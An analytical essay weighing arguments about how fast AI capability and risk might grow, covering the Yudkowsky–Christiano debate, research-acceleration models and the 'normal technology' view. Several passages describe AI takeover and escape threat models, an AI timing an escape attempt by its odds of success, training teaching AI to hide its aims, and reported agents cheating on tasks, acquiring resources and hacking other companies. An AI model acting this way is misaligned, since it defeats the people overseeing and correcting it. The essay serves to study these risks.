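Nothing so far explains why a jump would be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, try to explain this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its central claim, which The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes, is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The part of their case that bears on speed goes roughly like this:

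1. Developers train an AI by rewarding what it does, and many different aims would lead to the same behaviour in training.
2. These aims come apart when the AI has options that it never had in training.
3. A rapid gain in ability brings many such options at once.
4. Abilities carry over to new situations better than aims do, because the world corrects a mistaken belief but does not correct an unwanted aim.
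5. So an AI that has behaved well may stop doing so just as it becomes too capable for people to correct.

The human taste for sweetness shows how this can happen. It led our ancestors to ripe fruit, which was good for them, and now leads people to artificially sweetened drinks, which contain almost no nourishment. The taste has not changed, but people can now satisfy it in ways that did not exist when it evolved.

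Yudkowsky adds that an AI's behaviour could change abruptly even if its abilities did not. Suppose an AI wants to escape, and being caught would be nineteen times as bad for it as escaping would be good. It should then try only if its chance of success is above 95%. If that chance rose from 94% to 96%, the AI would go from behaving well to trying to escape, and its overseers would have learned very little about that risk from years of good conduct.

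The argument's main weakness is that its third premise assumes the rapid gain. If abilities grow in smaller steps, developers can see unwanted aims in weaker systems and try to correct them. Correction might still fail, because training could teach an AI to hide its aims instead of changing them, but people would get more than one attempt. Models trained on human writing do learn a great deal about what people want, as some critics point out, but an AI can learn this without coming to want the same things.

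Yudkowsky does not think that human survival depends on whether AI advances suddenly or gradually. He said in 2021 that he expected everyone to die even if AI advanced through many small innovations. Evidence of smooth progress therefore does not refute the book, nor is the book's conclusion evidence that a jump will happen.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano look for a bet

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this at length in an online chat. Christiano expected the value of AI to rise by small steps in many industries. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He expected coding assistants to improve gradually from a poor start, and to speed up programming a good deal before anything catastrophic happened. He also expected companies to invest trillions of dollars along the way.

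Yudkowsky expected hardly any of this to show up in the economy. His main forecast was that the world economy would keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He thought regulation and habit would keep most useful AI out of housing, medicine and transport, so a system could end the world without a slightly weaker one having earned a fortune first. He also doubted that greater size alone would give models like GPT-3 real generality, and expected that to take at least one big change in design. Christiano thought greater size would be enough, perhaps with a change in what training rewarded.

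Although their views are very different, the two men could hardly find anything to bet on. Christiano offered to bet on almost any number Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky replied that for the next few years he would extend the trends just as Christiano would. He expected some trends to break upwards but could not say which. He did predict that the time AI takes to go from barely competent to superhuman would keep shrinking from one task to the next, but he worried that Christiano would extrapolate the same trend and make the same prediction.

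AI's income would have been the natural test of the disagreement, but Yudkowsky thought regulation could keep people from using a powerful AI, which would then earn nothing. His most distinctive predictions were also hard to bet on because they concerned the final stage, when nobody would be alive to collect. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in February 2022, Christiano tried to get round these problems with a bet on economic growth. He was willing to give a 25% chance that automation would make the economy grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. He conceded that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

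They did find one clear disagreement. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of being good enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Someone who had found them equally credible should consider Yudkowsky twice as credible if AI succeeded, because he had thought success twice as likely. If AI failed, they should consider Christiano only about 10% more credible, because he had given failure a 92% chance and Yudkowsky 84%.

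In July 2025 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the human time limit. Yudkowsky had therefore won, or very nearly won, his bet with Christiano. The result shows that AI became good at mathematics sooner than either Christiano or Yudkowsky thought likely. It is weak evidence for a sudden jump, because a Google DeepMind system had reached silver-medal standard the year before.

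Other predictions from the chat have turned out in Christiano's favour. Yudkowsky said that once spending on a single AGI project passed $50 billion, an observer should begin to suspect that Christiano was right. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Coding assistants have also become very useful without an explosion, although Yudkowsky had said this would not surprise him.

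*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces the AI company Mechanize's critique of the 2025 book, in which the company complains that nothing could prove the book's case wrong. This goes a little too far, since Yudkowsky did name some observations that would count against him. But his theory predicts so little about the years before the catastrophe that surprises in those years are only weak evidence for it.

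### What they make of 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, which lists the events they thought most important. In 2025 AI agents began to complete software tasks that take hours. By March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon" the hacking ability of a nation state in its model Mythos. From May, agents were breaking loose inside OpenAI, and by July they were hacking other companies. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe swarms of agents that cooperated to cheat on their tasks, acquired resources and investigated their own mortality. *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026), published the same week, argued that the threat was real and that people must heed the warning signs immediately.

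These events support MIRI's claims about AI's aims more strongly than its claims about sudden jumps in ability. OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into another company, and outsiders learned how serious the episode was only weeks later. If Anthropic did not expect Mythos's abilities, that is the kind of surprise Yudkowsky predicted, though a surprise can occur without a break in the trend. But the trouble grew over several months, and people could still shut the agents down. Such warning signs do not quite fit the scenario in which the economy carries on as normal until everyone suddenly dies.

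In 2021, Yudkowsky said there might be a strange period before the jump, lasting perhaps three months or two years, when half-genius systems existed. If 2026 is part of that period, the jump is still to come, and nothing that has happened so far rules it out.

Christiano has become much more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

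## The case for fast growth without a jump

Christiano could become this alarmed without adopting Yudkowsky's view of how AI advances. In his view, progress is fast but continuous, and AI becomes dangerous because each improvement arrives sooner than the last, until people can no longer keep up.

### Weaker systems come first

"Takeoff speeds", Christiano's essay of February 2018, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Christiano expected this to happen, and he also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. An economy growing by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in eight years requires growth of about 9% a year, and doubling in four requires about 19%. Christiano predicted that the world would pass through these middle rates instead of jumping from 3% to 3,000%.

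His argument is short:

1. A worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so somebody will build a somewhat weaker AI before the most powerful one.
2. The somewhat weaker AI would have almost as large an effect on the world.
3. So the world will already have changed enormously when the most powerful AI arrives.

Yudkowsky rejects the second premise because a small shortfall in quality can greatly reduce how much a technology is used. The first version of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was not good enough to replace other ways of finding those shapes, but the second was good enough to start replacing them. Christiano thinks such cases are unusual in the history of technology, though he names nuclear weapons as a big exception.

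Each may be right about different kinds of work. A translation program that makes twice as many mistakes as a professional can still save people a lot of money, but a program that designs bridges is worthless if its designs are only nearly sound. Many tasks in the economy are like translation, so the premise is fairly plausible for output as a whole. It is less plausible for a particular dangerous skill, which may be useless until it is nearly perfect.

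World output is also a late indicator. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could grow steadily for years while still too small a part of the economy to affect the total. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output then grows by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third, and more than fivefold in the fourth. AI grows at the same rate throughout, but output doubles within a single year before it has completed a four-year doubling, so this takeoff would not be slow by Christiano's definition.

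### Why smooth growth is not reassuring

Christiano's definition concerns the order of the doublings, so they can come quickly. If output doubled in four years, then in two, then in one, then in six months, the takeoff would count as slow, even though the economy would have grown sixteenfold in seven and a half years.

Christiano now thinks something dangerous could happen much sooner than that. In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible.

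A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he gave figures for a shorter period. He said the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also said that, on the current path, there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. These numbers are one expert's judgement, not a calculation. But Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, so he is not an outsider and probably doesn't want to make the company look bad.

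AI could become dangerous quickly without a jump. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Christiano expects AI itself to accelerate progress. Christiano told Patel that people would probably lose control of the systems at some point during a rapid acceleration. Slowing down partway would be risky, because the laboratories' security is too weak to prevent the theft of a powerful model they had decided to hold back. People could observe more during smooth growth than during a jump, but they may not have a good point at which to stop.

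Christiano's forecast fits poorly with his own 2018 definition. World output was growing by only a few per cent a year in 2026, so if superintelligence arrived by late 2027, there would be no time for output to double over four years first. If superintelligence then doubled output within a year, the takeoff would be fast by that definition, even if each AI model had been only slightly better than the last. His 2018 claim about AI's abilities would still hold in this scenario, but his claim about the economy would not.

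### A model of AI that improves AI

A simple model from the economics of research shows how smooth growth could become so steep. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a given stock of chips can do with the best programs available. If S doubles, the same chips do twice as much. The model is:

growth rate of S = k × R^a × S^(−b)

R is the research effort, and k is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent a measures how productive extra effort is. Doubling the effort makes software improve twice as fast if a is 1, but only about 41% faster if a is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.7, each doubling of S cuts the growth a given effort produces by about 38%.

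With a fixed team of human researchers, progress slows. If b is 0.7 and the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes 9.7 months and the third almost 16. Companies have avoided this slowdown by hiring more researchers.

Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S. Putting S in place of R gives:

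growth rate of S is proportional to S^a × S^(−b) = S^(a−b)

Better software supplies more researchers, which speeds up progress, but improving it uses up the easier ideas, which slows progress down. If a is the strength of the first effect and b the strength of the second, growth is faster than exponential when a is larger than b, exponential when they are equal, and slower than exponential when a is smaller.

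The ratio a/b, called the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort when growth is steady. The table shows what happens if a is 1, the first doubling takes 6 months and the number of chips stays the same.

| b | Returns to research (a/b) | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 6, 4.9, 4.0, 3.2, 2.6 | 28 months |
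| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1, 12.0 | Over 12 years |

When b is 0.7, each doubling takes about 81% as long as the last (2^(−0.3) = 0.81). An infinite series of these doublings would take 6 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 32 months, so some limit must intervene before then, as in the accelerating case of Bostrom's relation. Even so, the first ten doublings would take a little over two years and make software about a thousand times as efficient.

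World population growth once accelerated in a similar way. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that the population took roughly 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and that the next four doublings took roughly 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people grew more food and found better ways to farm. Population growth has since slowed. Davidson and colleagues expect AI's acceleration to end too, as software approaches physical limits, so the important question is how far AI would progress before then.

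Progress could still be fast with a ratio below 1, because switching from human to AI researchers could itself greatly increase research effort. If AI multiplied that effort by ten and a were 1, the next doubling would take 18 days instead of 6 months. If b were 1.25, each later doubling would take 19% longer than the last, but thirteen doublings would still take only 27 months, compared with six and a half years at the old pace. If AI took over the research gradually, the speedup would be gradual too.

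### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate the ratio by comparing how fast software efficiency grew in the past with how fast research effort grew. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, the ratio is 1.5.

Efficiency can be measured by the computing power a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects several such measurements. OpenAI found that training an image-recognition system to the same standard took 44 times less computing power in 2019 than in 2012, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Eth and Davidson combined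 this with data on the falling cost of running the models and estimated a doubling time of about 6 months. They measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field.

Epoch AI has also estimated the ratio itself for several kinds of software. Davidson and colleagues report the estimates as about 1.4 for image recognition, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for automated problem solvers. The top and bottom rows of the table are close to the estimates for image recognition and chess.

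Researchers then have to adjust these figures for AI that does research. Better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run, and a more capable AI researcher is more useful than an extra copy of the old one. This raises the ratio, while a shortage of computing power for experiments lowers it. After both adjustments, Davidson and the economist Tom Houlden estimated a ratio of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson consider 0.5 to 2 reasonable.

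These ranges allow for both slowing and accelerating progress. When a is 1, a ratio of 0.4 means each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, while a ratio of 3.6 means it takes only about 60% as long. Davidson and colleagues give about a 50% chance that better software alone would keep AI progress accelerating if people did nothing to slow it. That seems fair, because the estimated ratios fall on both sides of 1 and most come from programs unlike the AI that would do the research.

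The past figures may also be too high. Some methods help large models much more than small ones, and companies have been training ever larger models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company's new methods appear to make training 3.3 times as efficient when tested on a model that uses three times the computing power of last year's. With last year's computing power, the same methods make training only 2.5 times as efficient. The smaller figure is the relevant one if AI improves software while the number of chips stays the same.

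Davidson thinks the error is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the models don't grow much in between. But the central estimate is so close to 1 that even a modest correction could move it below 1. As an illustration, going from 3.3 to 2.5 reduces the measured growth rate by about a quarter, which would lower a ratio of 1.2 to about 0.9.

AI could also improve chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate a ratio of roughly 4 for chip design, and a 65% chance that AI working on chip design alone would keep progress accelerating. They put the chance at 80% for AI and robots that build the chips. Because the ratios add together, an acceleration that uses better software, better chip designs and more chip factories is the most likely, at about 90%. It would start more slowly than one that needs only software, because factories take time to build.

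These probabilities don't measure how much progress AI would make before it hit a limit. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that such an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

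### The shortage of computing power

So far, the model has included researchers as the only input to research. AI research also needs experiments, which run on chips, and AI researchers cannot copy chips as they copy themselves. With the same chips, a much larger group of researchers may plan experiments better, but the number they can run won't grow in proportion to the size of the group.

We can add this to the model by splitting research effort (R) into labour (L) and computing power (C). Suppose R = L^0.6 × C^0.4. If AI multiplies the labour while the number of chips stays the same, R grows only in proportion to S^0.6, and the returns to research fall to 60% of what they were. A ratio of 1.4 becomes 0.84, so progress slows instead of accelerating. These weights are invented, but any weight on labour below about 0.7 would give the same result. A stronger version of the objection puts a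 ceiling on progress, so that past some point extra labour adds nothing.

Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If an experiment needs half as much as before, the same chips can run twice as many. The useful computing power then rises with S, so R becomes proportional to S^0.6 × S^0.4, which equals S, and the original ratio returns. Forethought responds similarly to the objection that each new model takes months to train, arguing that efficiency gains could shorten the training.

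This works well for experiments that a company can run on small models. It works much less well for methods that help only large models, because those have to be tested at full size. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) cites the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a breakthrough that helps only at large scale. AI researchers with small experimental budgets might never have noticed its value.

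In November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. The growth of Anthropic's training compute had not sped up. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that this counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power. However, it doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power would cap progress at several times today's pace, because a doubling is still below that cap.

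After reading the report, Davidson thinks that gains in AI's ability add much more research labour than he had believed, and that research effort produces somewhat more progress. He has changed his mind only slightly about computing power. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, though he writes that it "could still go either way". The companies have the data that would settle much of this, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several bottlenecks.

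### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The model so far says how progress would change once AI did the research, but not when that would happen. The AI Futures Project adds dates by defining milestones, estimating how good AI must be to reach each one, and simulating how quickly it will get there as it takes over more of the work. Its main milestones are:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
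- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

The project originally estimated the date of the Automated Coder from METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has huge weaknesses. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and people disagree about whether growth in time horizons will speed up.

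Since August they have preferred to use "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up engineers at leading companies. They estimate how often the excess of uplift over 1 doubles, then extend the trend. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast and the excess doubled every six months, uplift would go from 1.5 to 2, 3, 5 and 9 in two years. The simulation also has to account for "research taste", or skill at choosing which experiments to run, because fast coding helps a company little if it tests the wrong ideas.

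Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's report implies AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive simulation had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the simulated histories that contained this speed-up, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The date was later when they also required the histories to match a much smaller speed-up in May 2026.

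They checked this against simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending companies' own reports of uplift gave mid-2028. Taking everything together, they all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

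Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reached a similar result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She finds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. This essentially assumes that the returns to research exceed 1, so it is not separate evidence that they do.

The agreement between the project's methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on the same report about a single company. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up there was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Discarding the simulations that failed is sensible, but the ones that remain were among the extreme results of a model that was badly wrong about the previous three months, so they may have matched November's figure for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no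 firm conclusion.

The project's earlier record is decent but not perfect. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The project's dates have also shifted. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. It is reasonable to revise forecasts when the evidence changes, but dates that move this much in a year could easily move again, in either direction.

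The technologist Ramez Naam thinks these forecasts are far too early. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google about the tasks that AI completes inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from test results gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's data indicated and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated task lengths by a factor of more than 100. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

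This criticism has less force against the November forecast, which relies mainly on the speed of research and much less on time horizons. It still matters, because a company that replaced all its researchers would need AI that could handle long, messy projects, where Naam finds AI furthest behind the forecasts. AI can double the speed of research by doing the short tasks very quickly while people do the rest. But as long as some of the work needs people, they will limit the speed of the whole process.

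## The case for gradual risk

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this point about human limits to society as a whole. They expect AI to have about as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution, but over decades, because most of the work of changing an economy happens outside the companies that build AI. They also think the danger comes mainly from what people do with AI. If so, the danger should grow slowly too, and people should be able to deal with each problem as it comes.

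### From invention to reorganised work

Narayanan explained the argument in a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He divided the path from a new AI method to a changed economy into four stages. The table uses his example of software engineering, with speed limits from the talk and the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

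| Stage | In software engineering | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models get better at writing code | Computing power, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | Companies turn the models into coding agents | Poor reliability, and workplace knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Programmers find out how to get sound software from the agents | Habits, training and safety rules |
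| Adaptation | Firms might write their own software instead of buying it | The time it takes to reorganise companies, professions and laws |

Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software. His main precedent is electricity. Factories used to have one huge steam engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners who replaced the steam engine with electric power gained little. The large gains came when owners realized that electricity could go wherever they needed it and rearranged their factories around the production line. They also had to hire, train and manage workers differently, and the whole change took about 40 years.

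The product stage is slow wherever mistakes do serious harm. AlphaZero taught itself to play chess better than any person within hours, because losing a game of chess hurts nobody. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving and better data each improved the other. But this took more than twenty years, because the makers could not let their cars learn by crashing.

Hospitals have learned to be careful for the same reason. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already suspected.

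Narayanan's team also measured the reliability of AI agents, using models that three leading companies released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose sharply in that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent with 70% accuracy always succeeds on the same 70% of its tasks, a firm can safely give it those tasks. But if it has a 30% chance of failing on any task, a job with ten such steps would go right only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

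Even if AI did one step of a job perfectly, the other steps would take as long as before. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for the result. Suppose a project takes 30 days, 10 of them for coding. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 21 days, and it would take 20 even if the coding were instant.

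This is a good explanation of why impressive models have changed so little so far. But it assumes people keep doing the other 20 days' work. The limit would disappear if AI could do that work too and customers trusted it.

### Why intelligence may not bring power

The four stages concern how fast AI's effects arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate argument for why even a very intelligent AI need not be able to take control:

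1. A system is dangerous in proportion to its power to change the world.
2. People today are far more powerful than people were in the distant past, though their brains are much the same.
3. The extra power came from accumulated knowledge, tools and technology, so power does not follow from intelligence alone.
4. People can decide how many of these things an AI gets.
5. So AI can become much more capable without becoming much more powerful.

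They support the fourth step by pointing out that organisations extend trust gradually. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it steals them. Its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned long before anyone put a robot like it in charge of a factory. Computer security has a similar rule, "least privilege", which gives each program only the access it needs for its task.

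They add that no amount of intelligence would solve some problems. Nobody will predict the weather exactly a year ahead, because tiny disturbances grow until they make the forecast useless. A new drug usually needs 10 to 15 years of trials with thousands of patients, and a cleverer chemist cannot make the patients fall ill or recover sooner.

The fourth step is the weakest. Early humans got their tools by using their intelligence, not from a more powerful species. An AI that is good at hacking could similarly obtain access that nobody meant it to have. It might also behave well during its trial period because it knows it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI models sometimes deceive people, but they regard this as an engineering problem. The people checking a model can examine its internal workings and use other AI systems to help. That may prove right, but it is a prediction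 about future research, and the historical comparison does not support it.

### Hanson's many small pieces

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion for different reasons in a 2008 online debate with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought a single project might build an AI that improved itself until it outmatched the rest of the world. Hanson doubted that improving any one thing would make such a project's AI better at everything.

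In his view, being capable mostly means knowing many separate things, such as how to price insurance, weld a pipe or calm an angry customer. People discover these things one at a time, and most of them are little use outside their field. Suppose the world makes 1,000 such discoveries a year and the best AI project makes 20 of them. If the project becomes twice as productive, it makes 40, but it still depends on others for the other 980. It will do better by buying, selling and copying discoveries than by working alone, so its rivals will improve along with it.

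Yudkowsky pointed to the human brain, a single design that learned all these trades. Today's language models partly support both sides. The models need a vast amount of human writing, as one would expect if ability is mostly knowledge. But a single training method teaches one system law, medicine and programming, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

Hanson has been more clearly right about the race between projects. Kapoor and Narayanan write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that rivals can match the leading models within months, and that models anyone can download are also only months behind. But a lead of a few months would matter much more if AI research sped up enough to make several years' progress in that time.

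Hanson's argument is also about who gets ahead, not how fast everyone moves. He thought the world economy might double in a month or less once machines could do nearly all the work. If a hundred companies acquired a dangerous ability within the same few months, that would not obviously be safer than if only one did.

### How society adapts

The gradual view depends on defences, laws and working practices improving at about the same rate as the danger from AI, not on AI staying harmless. Suppose criminals send 1,000 fraudulent emails to a company's staff and the filters stop 90%, so 100 get through. If AI lets the criminals send 10,000, but better filters stop 99%, then 100 still get through.

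One precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. It has outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download it free. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that it mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems and can fix the flaws they find.

Law can change companies' incentives as well. Meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies once competed by cutting corners on safety, because other people suffered the harm. Regulators stopped this by making the companies pay for it. Among self-driving car firms, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that the link between safety and success was causal. It acknowledges that regulation worked less well for social media, because it was hard to prove that a recommendation system had harmed anyone and regulators were slow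 to act.

Whether society can keep up depends on how long it takes to respond. Suppose defences are always just good enough to stop the attackers of two years ago. If attackers' abilities double every ten years, they are about 15% greater than the defences can handle. If they double every year, they are four times as great, and if they double every three months, 256 times. Defenders can use AI to respond faster, but someone at a hospital still has to install a software fix and check that the scanners work afterwards.

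Our past success in adapting to dangers is encouraging only if AI's harmful abilities grow about as slowly as those dangers did. They could grow faster even if AI's ordinary uses grow slowly.

### Slow effects and stalled progress

The argument for gradual risk is about what happens after AI improves, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) think it would hold however quickly AI methods advanced. People often confuse it with the claim that AI is about to stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some people, and told these new supporters that they might have misunderstood it.

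The results of 2026 count against the claim that progress is stalling. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published by Interconnects in March, Nathan Lambert predicted a year or more of rapid progress at the cutting edge. But he found it hard to imagine language models taking another big step and was unsure what they would master next outside coding and computer use. By September an OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

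The same results are much weaker evidence against the gradual view, since proving theorems doesn't change how a hospital runs. But they do weaken one argument for it. Narayanan said in July that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great scientific insights that connect two distant fields. He allowed for exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics and called his explanations hypotheses, but Navier–Stokes is a large exception, and it came soon after he spoke.

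He can fairly reply that a proof is easy to check, and that AI has always been best at work a computer can mark right or wrong. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between checkable tasks and open-ended ones. They gave leading agents open-ended AI research problems, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This is useful evidence about the agents of mid-2026, but it could go out of date within months, and the researchers plan to repeat the test regularly.

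### What AI has changed by late 2026

AI has clearly reached many people quickly, given the size of ChatGPT's audience, but its effect on output depends on how much of their work people do with it. The 2024 survey found that most American users turned to AI only rarely, and its results implied a productivity gain of just 0.125% to 0.875%. This estimate in effect assumes that AI makes an hour's work 25% more productive. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of their working hours to raise productivity by 10%.

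The American figures for 2026 showed no sign of such a gain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, an increase at the low end of the range for the past two years. The economy was growing at an annual rate of 4.3%, a figure the government had revised upwards partly because of investment in AI. But companies build data centres mostly because of what they expect from AI, so this investment is weak evidence that AI is already benefiting its users.

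The evidence on jobs is more mixed. Narayanan points out that the number of radiologists has grown since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that there would soon be almost none. The number of human translators has stayed about the same, although AI came close to matching them nearly ten years ago. When AI makes a task cheaper, people often want more of it.

However, Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) covers a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from people employers never hired, so it would not show up in news of layoffs. The report names AI as a possible cause. AI can hardly be the whole cause, because the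 decline began when ChatGPT was five months old and few firms relied on it, but it may well have added to the decline since.

Persuasion is a good test of the gradual view because Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of about one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

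The chatbot could therefore persuade people very well, but it had little effect when its arguments were scattered through ordinary use. The gradual view predicts this gap between capability and effect. The gap is only partly reassuring, because a one-point shift could decide a close vote if the same chatbot talked to most of the voters, and anyone who can get people into an open argument with an AI can expect a much larger effect.

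Another 2026 result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction less well. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that giving to charity is a poor test, because people often do it willingly. Their prediction therefore still holds in its narrow form, but in the broader sense AI has become more persuasive than the professionals.

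### Where slow adoption gives no protection

A hospital may take years to approve an AI tool, but a criminal can start using it the day it comes out, without convincing a committee or retraining staff. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this, and say their argument about jobs depends on how slowly AI spreads, but their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability. Slow adoption can even make misuse worse, because many of the people who need better defences are slow adopters. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as being at real risk.

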